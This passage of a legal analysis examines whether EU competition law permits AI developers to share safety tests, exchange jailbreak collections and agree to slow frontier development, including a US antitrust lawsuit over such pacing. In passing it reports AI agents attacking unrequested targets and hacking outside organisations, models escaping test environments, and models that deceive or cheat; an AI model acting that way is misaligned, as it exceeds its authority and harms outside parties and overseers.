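Under *Wouters*, a court decides afterwards whether the firms' objective was legitimate, but the firms describe that objective themselves and can choose a description that suits their agreement. Article 210a reduces this problem because legislators chose the aims and firms must specify a standard above the legal minimum. Courts can still disagree about what is indispensable, but firms know which objective they must prove.

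The article also provides for supervision. Farmers can ask for an opinion before they start, and an authority can stop an agreement that goes too far. A group of manufacturers that relied on *Wouters* would face no supervision until an authority or a customer took them to court. Austria's statute defines the objective but adds no comparable procedure.

Exemptions made by lawmakers differ in how much legal certainty they give. Farmers can even agree on guide prices, which no firm could safely do under *Wouters*. Firms in Austria can rely on the Austrian statute only until someone shows that their agreement affects trade between member states.

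The EU's legislators cannot give other industries their own Article 210a, because no equivalent of Article 42 TFEU lets them decide whether competition law applies to those industries. The lack of an equivalent would also be an obstacle to an antitrust waiver for AI developers. The nearest substitute is a block exemption, a regulation that applies Article 101(3) to a whole category of agreements. Galli and Santoni note that, unlike guidelines, it would bind national authorities and courts. But it would have to respect the four conditions of Article 101(3), including the fair share for consumers. In 2023, the Commission chose to issue guidelines instead.

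## Shared safety tests and standards for AI

EU legislators have not given AI developers an exemption like the one for farmers, so a shared safety standard has to comply with Article 101 as it stands. Most of what frontier developers do together today probably complies. Complying gets harder when a company may release its model only if the model passes a shared test.

### What developers already do together

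The main body for this cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that started in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum works on biological and cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

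In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. They had spent about a year defining its scope with their lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
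- Threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. But outsiders know very little about how the exchange works. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information.

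*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, which Felstead regards as a possible shortcoming because tests on unreleased models could find problems earlier. Using public models was an advantage under competition law, because neither company had to show the other what it would sell next.

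Common risk thresholds are less developed. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks, but this falls well short of an agreement on what the thresholds should be. The Forum published another brief in March on reporting tiers for biological safety tests. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to common capability thresholds, but gives no source.

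### Fourteen forms of cooperation under Article 101

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield assessed fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate. They applied the Commission's 2011 guidelines, which the Commission replaced in 2023, but the paper's main concerns still apply. They also point out that EU law covers agreements between American companies if these affect competition in the EU.

| Form of cooperation | Hua and Belfield's assessment |
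|---|---|
| Assist Clause: stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead | High risk if companies agree on it together |
| Windfall Clause: give away part of any extreme profits | Low risk, unless companies sell less to avoid paying |
| Secure enclaves: protected environments for running software | Low risk with hardware makers; a standard if rivals agree on them |
| Mutual monitoring, shared attack exercises, incident sharing, accounting for computing power | Rivals may learn about one another's plans, technology or costs |
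| Advance notice to rivals of a publication or release | May lead to an agreement to delay, possibly a restriction by object |
| Lending staff to rivals | Sensitive information may leak |
| Audits by a third party | Low risk if the auditor is independent and open to all |
| Rewards for finding bias or safety faults | Generally low risk |
| Common benchmarks, common audit trails | Low risk if rivals can help set the standard and use it |
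| Norms for publication and release | Voluntary guidance is usually fine; a ban may be a restriction by object |

Their usual advice is to act alone where possible, and otherwise to use an independent third party and share only the information the purpose requires. A third party does not help if it just passes secrets between competitors. Hua and Belfield cite a Swiss consultancy that the EU courts held liable for helping to run a chemicals cartel.

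Companies could infringe Article 101(1) simply by agreeing to adopt the Assist Clause from OpenAI's 2018 charter, even if they never had to act on it. The clause might improve safety more if more companies stopped racing, but an exemption under Article 101(3) requires that some competition remain. The companies would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition law normally assumes that rivalry improves products.

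Safety itself can count as a benefit. In 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture for a new kind of car glass partly because the glass would make driving safer. Engineers can test glass, but it is harder to show that slowing a technology race would prevent accidents, because nobody can rerun the race at a slower speed.

Hua and Belfield mention *Wouters* once, in a footnote, as another route out of the prohibition. They add that the rule in *Wouters*, unlike the Assist Clause, had a public-law character. They treat safety mainly as a gain in quality that companies must prove and pass on to their customers, and do not develop a separate public-interest argument.

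That was probably the right choice. The objection about public authority is weaker since *ROGON*, but the most ambitious forms in the table are the most likely to be restrictions by object, which the exception no longer covers.

### Similar concerns in American law

Felstead reaches similar conclusions about Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. American courts usually condemn price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output without examining their effects. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive this weighing but that legal uncertainty may still deter companies. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on the subject.

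The Forum's members did sign their agreement and share information, which is some evidence that the deterrent is limited. However, they may have left out anything their lawyers thought risky.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the effects of joint research and testing. Companies that notify the authorities of such a project can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead notes that the statute excludes restrictions on output. It would therefore help five companies design a test together, but probably would not cover a promise to withhold models that fail it. European developers cannot rely on this statute, but the distinction between joint testing and restricting output matters just as much under Article 101.

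### A common test, and whether it serves sustainability

Suppose five frontier developers adopt a common test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each promises to run the test on every new model and publish the results before release. Each company still decides for itself whether to release the model, whatever the results.

An agreement on shared AI safety tests could count as a sustainability agreement. The Commission does not list AI safety among its examples, but the list is open-ended and includes human rights and resilient infrastructure. A test that helps protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks fits fairly well, as does one that helps prevent an engineered pandemic, which could harm future generations as well as people alive today.

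The counter-argument is that the Commission's definition concerns society's use of resources, and that if every safety measure counted, the term would also cover seat belts and fire alarms. This objection is reasonable for vague aims such as "responsible AI" and for tests of ordinary quality, such as how often a model gives wrong answers, but it is weaker for a test for specific dangers to the public. An authority could decide either way on such a test, but the developers would have a respectable case.

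Under the ordinary conditions for technical standards, as Hua and Belfield describe them, members should remain free to sell products that do not comply, but the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards lets participants bind themselves to comply. Developers who only want to design a test therefore do not need to have it classed as a sustainability standard, but that classification would help them if they want binding commitments from one another.

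### The test under the soft safe harbour

All interested competitors must be able to take part in a transparent procedure. The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to have a track record of safety and the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Hua and Belfield accept technical competence as an entry requirement for standard-setting, provided the rules are objective and apply equally to everyone. A safety record is harder to judge objectively, especially when the applicant's rivals are judging it. The Forum's members could avoid this problem by letting other developers, such as xAI or Mistral, work on the test without joining the Forum.

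The agreement must not oblige outsiders to comply, even indirectly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. If all three refused to host models without published test results, smaller developers would have little choice but to take the test.

Participants must remain free to exceed the shared standards. The agreement meets this condition as long as each developer can run tougher tests and publish more than the others.

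One condition is that participants exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard requires, which can be hard to meet when they share safety information. The European Law Blog argues that safety information can reveal a good deal about a company's business. Testing protocols may indicate its costs, and plans for complying with safety rules may indicate when it will release a model.

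Publishing results three months before release would reveal to competitors that a new model is coming and roughly what it can do. Publishing them one day before would reveal less, but would leave outsiders almost no time to object. The developers would have to choose the shortest interval that still gives outsiders a useful warning. Publishing the results is safer than sending them only to one another, because customers and other rivals learn the same things at the same time. But it is not a complete defence. Hua and Belfield cite a case in which the Commission objected to shipping companies' public announcements of future price increases.

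Everyone must also have effective and non-discriminatory access to the standard. Publishing a list of questions about making pathogens could be dangerous, and developers could train their models to hide what they know about those questions. But if only the five know the questions, they can prepare for the test in a way that newcomers cannot. An independent body could keep the questions secret from all developers and test any company's model for the same fee.

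Finally, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together hold no more than 20% of every market it affects. Five leading developers would almost certainly exceed 20% in at least one market, so they have to keep the test cheap and quick. A €2 million test for a model that earns €1 billion would cost 0.2% of revenue. In its clothing example, the Commission treated a price rise of up to 2% as insignificant. Delay is more likely to be a problem. Most buyers would barely notice a two-week wait, but six months without a better model could count as a fall in quality.

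With an independent tester, open participation and a short wait, the agreement could plausibly meet all six conditions.

### When a failed test blocks a release

The developers might go further and agree not to release any model that scores above a certain danger level until they have fixed the problem. This agreement may no longer count as a standard, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the participants' output. The developers could reply that they are only replacing a dangerous model with a safer one, much as the washing machine makers replaced inefficient machines. That argument is convincing if the repair takes a few weeks, but less so if nobody knows how to make the model safe, because the agreement then keeps it off the market indefinitely.

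Hua and Belfield think norms forbidding a release altogether could be restrictions by object. They also suggest less restrictive measures for dangerous research, such as sharing it with an authorised group or withholding only the most dangerous parts. Developers would have to explain why similar limits on access to a model would not be enough.

Another problem is that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model clears it, as aicentral argues. A developer whose models are good at chemistry but poor at hacking would gain from a strict limit on hacking. If independent experts set the limits before anyone knew the scores, the agreement would be harder to abuse, but it would still restrict what the companies can sell.

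If the developers need an exemption, the fair-share condition is a further obstacle. A simplified calculation shows how uncertain the result would be:

1. Suppose a pandemic caused with the help of AI would cost Europe €500 billion, and the agreement lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points a year. The expected benefit is €500 million a year.
2. If the developers' customers make up 45% of the people at risk, their share is €225 million.
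3. If delayed releases cost these customers €200 million a year, they gain €25 million on balance and the agreement meets the condition.
4. If the agreement lowers the chance by only 0.05 points, their share falls to €112.5 million and the agreement fails.

Nobody can currently estimate such a small change in probability reliably. ACM had much better figures for the Dutch coal plants, and it still refused to give the producers the benefit of the doubt. Developers have one advantage over the wood-stain makers, because many of the developers' customers are also potential victims, but this helps little if they can't show how much the agreement reduces the danger.

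### A minimum and a ceiling

The original agreement sets a minimum, because each developer must run at least the common test. It would set a ceiling if the five also agreed not to publish tougher tests or not to advertise that their models are safer than others. The Commission would probably treat that as a restriction by object, as it did the car makers' very similar agreement not to compete over recycling figures, even if the developers had respectable reasons such as keeping results comparable or avoiding public alarm.

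Developers could hardly deny that they compete on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential parameter of competition between AI companies. According to the European Law Blog, the Commission took a similar view of privacy when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn. Comparable test results can even increase competition, because a hospital or bank choosing a model can see which one is harder to misuse.

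A minimum might also gradually become a maximum without any further agreement. If customers and regulators accept the common test as sufficient, a developer gains little by doing more. In the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company applied its own tests to the other's models and could find problems the other had missed. If all five developers rely on the same test, they will all miss whatever it fails to detect. This is a good reason to allow other tests, apart from competition law.

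### How far the AI Act helps

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The five developers might therefore argue that their agreement only helps them obey the law.

| Duty | What it leaves open | What developers could safely do together |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the most capable models (Article 55) | Which dangerous-capability test to use and what score is acceptable | Develop testing methods |
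| Reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Which safeguards to choose | Discuss general techniques |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Little about the recipient: reports go to the authorities | Agree on a common form |
| Keep technical documentation (Article 53) | Relatively little, since an annex lists the contents | Use a common template |

The duties to report and to keep documentation are the most precise, but common forms and templates need little justification because they hardly restrict competition. The duty to evaluate supports work on a shared test, though it does not require five companies to use the same one. None of these duties requires developers to agree on a score above which no one may release a model.

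The Commission's guidelines do not fill the gap, because paragraph 528 covers international treaties, not EU law, and no treaty sets a precise test for dangerous AI capabilities.

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice, which set out how developers can meet their duties. A code helps because each developer can follow a public document without making a separate agreement with its rivals. Felstead notes that developers who pause because the law requires it do not violate American antitrust law. But a signatory to a code could not claim in Europe that the law had left it no choice, because adherence is voluntary.

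It is also uncertain how far the AI Act applies before a model is released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Until this is clear, developers will find it hard to defend a joint rule on internal testing as mere compliance with the Act.

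### What the Portuguese banks judgment adds

In Case C-298/22, Portuguese banks had exchanged information with each other, only some of which consumer law required them to disclose. As the European Law Blog explains, the CJEU held that an exchange required by law cannot infringe Article 101 if it influences the market no more than complying with the law already does. The Portuguese court nevertheless upheld the infringement. It did not accept that the banks' information on prices, quantities, costs and demand merely repeated what they had to disclose.

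The competition risk for the five developers depends largely on who receives the information. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority. Competitors may read any report that the authority publishes. But if the developers send one another their full reports, including when each expects to repair its model and resume a launch, they go beyond their legal duty and reduce the uncertainty on which competition depends.

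This does not make the Forum's existing exchange unlawful. When a company shares a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, its competitors learn what to repair, but usually nothing about prices or release dates. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive. A company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model has become very good at hacking also reveals how good the model is. The developers would have to limit the warning to what others need to protect themselves, or give it to an independent body that removes the commercial details.

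### Does this cooperation need *Wouters*?

Most cooperation on AI safety testing does not require a court to weigh safety against competition. For example, developers can exchange jailbreaks, test one another's public models and publish the results of a common test. An agreement to use a slightly more expensive test might need an exemption under Article 101(3), but developers could point to the benefits for their own customers. They could also ask the Commission for a guidance letter. Neither of the two letters it issued in 2025 concerned AI safety, so the question would be new.

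Developers would most want the exception for the agreement to block releases, because much of the benefit goes to people who never use their models. But this is also the agreement that an authority is most likely to class as a restriction by object, and the exception does not apply to such restrictions.

*Wouters* could be more useful for a narrower restriction. Suppose the Forum refuses to give dangerous test material to a developer that cannot keep it secure, and the developer finds it harder to sell its model without the test. The restriction is a by-product of keeping the material secret, and protecting the public from biological weapons is surely a legitimate objective. The Forum is also an association, like the bodies in the Court's earlier cases. The excluded developer would reply that an independent body could run the test without handing over the material. If a competent body is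 willing, the Forum will have trouble proving the exclusion is necessary.

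## An agreement to slow frontier AI development

Under a pacing agreement, frontier developers would commit to slowing capability development or releases while safety work catches up. Unlike a shared safety test, such an agreement would stop each developer from starting to build its next model whenever it likes. In September 2026 the head of a leading developer publicly proposed that the industry coordinate in this way. Six days later, four subscribers sued his company and three of its rivals under American antitrust law.

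### What Amodei proposed

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers increasingly used AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

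He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
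3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he even suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles.

Under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023.

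The second step is the difficult one for competition law, because a company can take the first alone by admitting evaluators, and governments would negotiate the third. Amodei knew this. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says these conversations would be about joint limits on the pace of development.

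A waiver for conversations might not cover the limits agreed in them. It would also have no effect on Article 101. EU lawmakers could not easily add their own waiver, because the power they used to exempt farmers does not extend to AI.

Amodei wanted regulation as well as private coordination. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he called regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

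An Axios article, republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), adds that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government could have authority to block training or releases. But eleven weeks after the first essay, the United States had no new law on the subject.

### Endorsements and agreements

Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan's general direction. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply fully endorsed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow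 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

None of these public replies specifies a capability level, a starting date or a length of delay, so it is hard to say what the companies agreed to do apart from admitting evaluators, which each company can do alone.

Two later statements are more awkward for the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports a post in which Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said that OpenAI could start work before Congress passed a law or the companies received an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several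 weeks. That work may have been limited to exchanging safety information, as the companies already do through the Frontier Model Forum. If the companies discussed when each would train or release its next model, the risk under Article 101 would be much greater.

The companies' later conduct does not look like a common slowdown. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Releases are only a rough guide, since the models may have finished training before September, but a cartel that had agreed to slow down would probably show some sign of it.

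Article 101 also covers coordination looser than an agreement. Anthropic's announcement that it would not start pretraining until January gave rivals information about its timetable. But the company had an ordinary reason to disclose the delay, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A public announcement does not prove coordination, but it may help an authority prove it if rivals respond with matching delays.

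### The *Buist* lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* in a federal court in northern California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want to represent all individual US subscribers who have paid for these services since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

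The plaintiffs ask for triple damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates. They do not object if one company slows down on its own for safety reasons. Their central argument, as CBS News quotes it, is that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

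This evidence seems thin. A careful company should ask whether a plan would be lawful, and general support for slowing down is not a commitment to do it. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, because it refers to actual contact between the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by 3 October. The plaintiffs have not yet shown that any pacing agreement exists.

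### Who would benefit from a slowdown

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies most. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, argued in November that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals but the makers of small custom models cannot. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

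Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in a post that The Code archived. In Anthropic's preferred version, pacing would apply to the very best models and would not constrain companies catching up. He argued that this version would hurt frontier developers' business.

He has a point about the leader's position relative to everyone else. Unlike the fixed cost of an audit, a delay would not apply to a company that trains smaller models. But the leaders would also gain from a joint delay, because each could keep earning money from its current model without worrying that one of the others was about to release a better one. Some of the washing machine makers received a similar assurance, and the Commission counted it against them.

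Supporters of coordination also disagree about whether they need a waiver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put this question to the contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In Europe, the corresponding question is whether an agreement to slow development could pass the *Wouters* test or meet the conditions of Article 101(3). The answer depends on the agreement's terms.

### A three-month delay under *Wouters*

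Suppose four frontier developers sign a contract not to train any model above a set capability level for three months. Independent evaluators decide which planned models exceed that level. The developers may still sell their existing models, set their own prices, train smaller models and do safety research. This example follows AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction.

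For the moment, assume that the contract is not a restriction by object, so that the *Wouters* exception is available.

Four competitors have made the rule for themselves. After *ROGON* they need no public authority, but every case where the Court has applied the exception involved an association. The developers could adopt the rule through the Frontier Model Forum, although xAI was not on the list of members that the Forum's director gave Congress in June. The Forum also does not run AI development the way a federation runs a sport. Amodei seems to see the weakness of private rules, as thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

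The objective is easier to defend. Protecting people from cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and AI systems beyond human control is surely legitimate, and Article 168 TFEU requires the EU to ensure a high level of health protection in all its policies. But the developers may have other objectives too. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese state newspaper China Daily dismissed the plan as a club that drafts its rules before it announces the guest list.

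One can read Amodei's sentence more charitably, as the usual argument about a first-mover disadvantage. But a European court would have no reason to treat an American lead over other countries as a public interest, so the developers would have to defend the delay on safety grounds alone.

### Would the delay make AI safer?

It is harder to show that the delay is inherent in this objective. The Dutch Bar's ban removed a conflict of duties directly, whereas a three-month delay only gives developers time, and any public benefit depends on how they use it.

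Labs might use a slowdown to study how current models deceive or cheat, secure their systems against theft and repair faulty training environments. The Hugging Face attack also supports limiting training and internal use as well as sales. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing, so a promise not to release it would not have helped.

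The developers might also spend the three months buying chips and planning a larger training run. The next model would then arrive only slightly later, and it might be more capable. To show that the delay is inherent in protecting the public, the developers would need to specify the safety work in the contract and let a third party check that they do it.

Compliance with the delay is hard to check. thezvi reports that developers have given evaluators some access, but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see which models a company is training cannot confirm that it is keeping to the delay.

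### Could something milder work?

The most obvious alternative is for each developer to pause on its own. Anthropic has already done so, postponing pretraining by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, a month longer than the delay in the test agreement.

This resembles what the Dutch supermarkets did when they improved their chicken without an agreement. But Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding back Mythos, and Freedom Bunker reports that he called even six weeks "very substantial", since US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A single developer can therefore pause, but if its rivals continue, dangerous models may arrive almost as soon as before. A unilateral pause is therefore probably less effective than a joint one.

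Outsiders also cannot verify such a pause, as Tech Trenches complains. Only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to start pretraining, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A competition authority would reasonably ask for better evidence that acting alone fails.

Regulation is another alternative, and Amodei has said that it would work better than cooperation. A wait required by law would bind every developer and make a legislature responsible for the cost. As with washing machines, the possibility of a law should not make a private agreement unnecessary. President Trump has called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", so early American legislation on the pace of development looks unlikely.

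Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that Amodei does not mention them. But Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, notes that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. Since a training delay applies at this stage, the developers could argue that their agreement adds to what the law already requires.

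They would have more trouble explaining why a narrower agreement would not be enough. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop future ones, with an exception for safety work. If four developers agreed on a longer wait, they could still train and sell new models, but AI would speed up its own development less. This would address Amodei's first concern with less harm to users. It would do little about a dangerous model that escapes during training or testing, so whether it would be enough again depends on how the developers describe their objective.

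### Exit conditions and developers that do not stop

Three months is a guess at how long the safety work will take. If the work takes six weeks, the second half of the delay restricts competition for no benefit, and if it takes a year, the agreement ends before the models are safe. Ending the delay when specified safeguards are in place, such as protection of the model against theft, would suit the purpose better, but without a maximum length the delay could become an indefinite ban. A court would probably prefer a contract under which each developer may resume once an independent evaluator confirms its safeguards, and all may resume after three months at the latest.

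That would also reduce the advantage to slower companies, because a developer that had already done the work would not have to wait for the others.

The agreement binds only its four parties, which affects both its benefits and its harm. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, one three-month delay would halve it and a second would eliminate it. After that, the most capable models may come from companies that have made no commitments. An American company outside the agreement that is only one month behind could overtake the four before the first delay ends.

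The developers might add a clause that releases them if an outsider passes the capability level. This would protect them from being overtaken, but the agreement would stop working whenever a rival refused to cooperate.

Strong outsiders help the case for proportionality in one respect, because users can turn to them for better models and competition does not disappear. But they also make the agreement less effective, because they could build the dangerous models during the delay. So the developers would need a fairly narrow set of facts, in which outsiders are strong enough to compete for customers but too far behind to build those models before the delay ends.

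### Is it a restriction by object?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the agreement is not a restriction by object.

The case for classifying it that way is straightforward. The Treaty expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development, and four leading competitors would be agreeing not to develop better products. The Commission fined the car makers for less, since they never settled on a common AdBlue tank. Under *Tondela*, the aim of protecting the public would not be decisive.

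On the other view, a short delay with independent supervision is very different from a secret cartel. The developers would still compete on price, speed, applications and smaller models, and they would gain no control over who buys what. They would also announce their understanding and explain the reasons for it, whereas the car makers kept theirs from customers. A court might also find that a delay that ends automatically has no "manifest anticompetitive rationale", the phrase used in *Tondela*.

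Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured discussions of common standards may be possible if they do not impede entry or expansion, but warns that coordination on the pace of development could raise problems under Article 101 if it restricts innovation or disadvantages newcomers.

The test agreement leaves newcomers free until they reach the capability level, but it openly restricts innovation by the four companies, because that is how it is meant to work. An authority would therefore probably call it a restriction by object. An agreement that set the safeguards and let each developer decide when to train would have a much better chance of avoiding that classification.

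### What the exemption would require

That leaves Article 101(3), under which the delay would have to benefit the developers' users by at least as much as it costs them.

The following figures are invented. Suppose the delay costs users €20 billion, because 400 million of them each wait three months for improvements worth €50. Suppose it also makes an AI catastrophe less likely, and that such a catastrophe would cost €10 trillion worldwide. The reduction in risk at which the delay pays for itself is:

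break-even reduction = cost of the delay ÷ loss from the catastrophe = €20 billion ÷ €10,000 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

If the delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, the expected loss falls by €20 billion and the two sides are equal.

That calculation includes benefits to everyone, but the Commission counts only those that reach users of the product. If the loss were spread evenly over the world's population, 400 million users would bear about 5% of it. They are probably richer than average, so their share of the monetary loss might be higher, say 20%. The table shows the net result for each way of counting.

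| Reduction in risk | Everyone's benefits count | Users bear 20% of the loss | Users bear 5% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | −€15 billion | −€19 billion | −€19.75 billion |
| 0.2 points | 0 | −€16 billion | −€19 billion |
| 1 point | +€80 billion | 0 | −€15 billion |
| 4 points | +€380 billion | +€60 billion | 0 |

The break-even point moves from 0.2 to 4 percentage points even though the facts about AI stay the same. An Advocate General has suggested that "consumer" might include anyone exposed to the economic activity. That reading would bring the calculation close to the first column, but the Court has not adopted it.

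The assumed loss matters just as much. Amodei estimated that a swarm that takes over the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a loss of €500 billion, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points even if everyone's benefits counted, while 0.02 percentage points would be enough for a loss of €100 trillion.

Whether a cut of 0.2 points is plausible depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If the chance of a €10 trillion catastrophe is 10%, the delay has to remove one-fiftieth of it. At 1% it has to remove a fifth, and at 0.1% it cannot pay for itself even if it removes the danger completely. Estimates of the risk differ by more than this. Infobae mentions that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, while the American president does not believe in the danger at all. Amodei told CBS News that the probability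 of something bad happening is very low if companies build AI in the right way and very high if they don't. None of these estimates shows how much a three-month delay would change the risk.

The delay could also raise some risks. If it reduced the danger from the four developers by 0.3 points but added 0.15 points because a less careful outsider got ahead, the net reduction would be 0.15 points. The agreement would then fail even on the most generous count.

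If benefits to non-users count, costs to non-users should count too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If waiting three months for better models delayed new treatments and this cost people who do not use AI €30 billion, the total cost would be €50 billion and the break-even point would rise to 0.5 points.

If any reduction in the probability of human extinction justified a delay, on the ground that extinction has no price, the same reasoning would justify a delay of ten years or a ban on any technology with a conceivable catastrophic risk. An authority that accepted this reasoning could not tell a proportionate agreement from an excessive one. The developers would do better to present evidence about particular dangers, such as how often agents attack forbidden targets before and after a specific repair.

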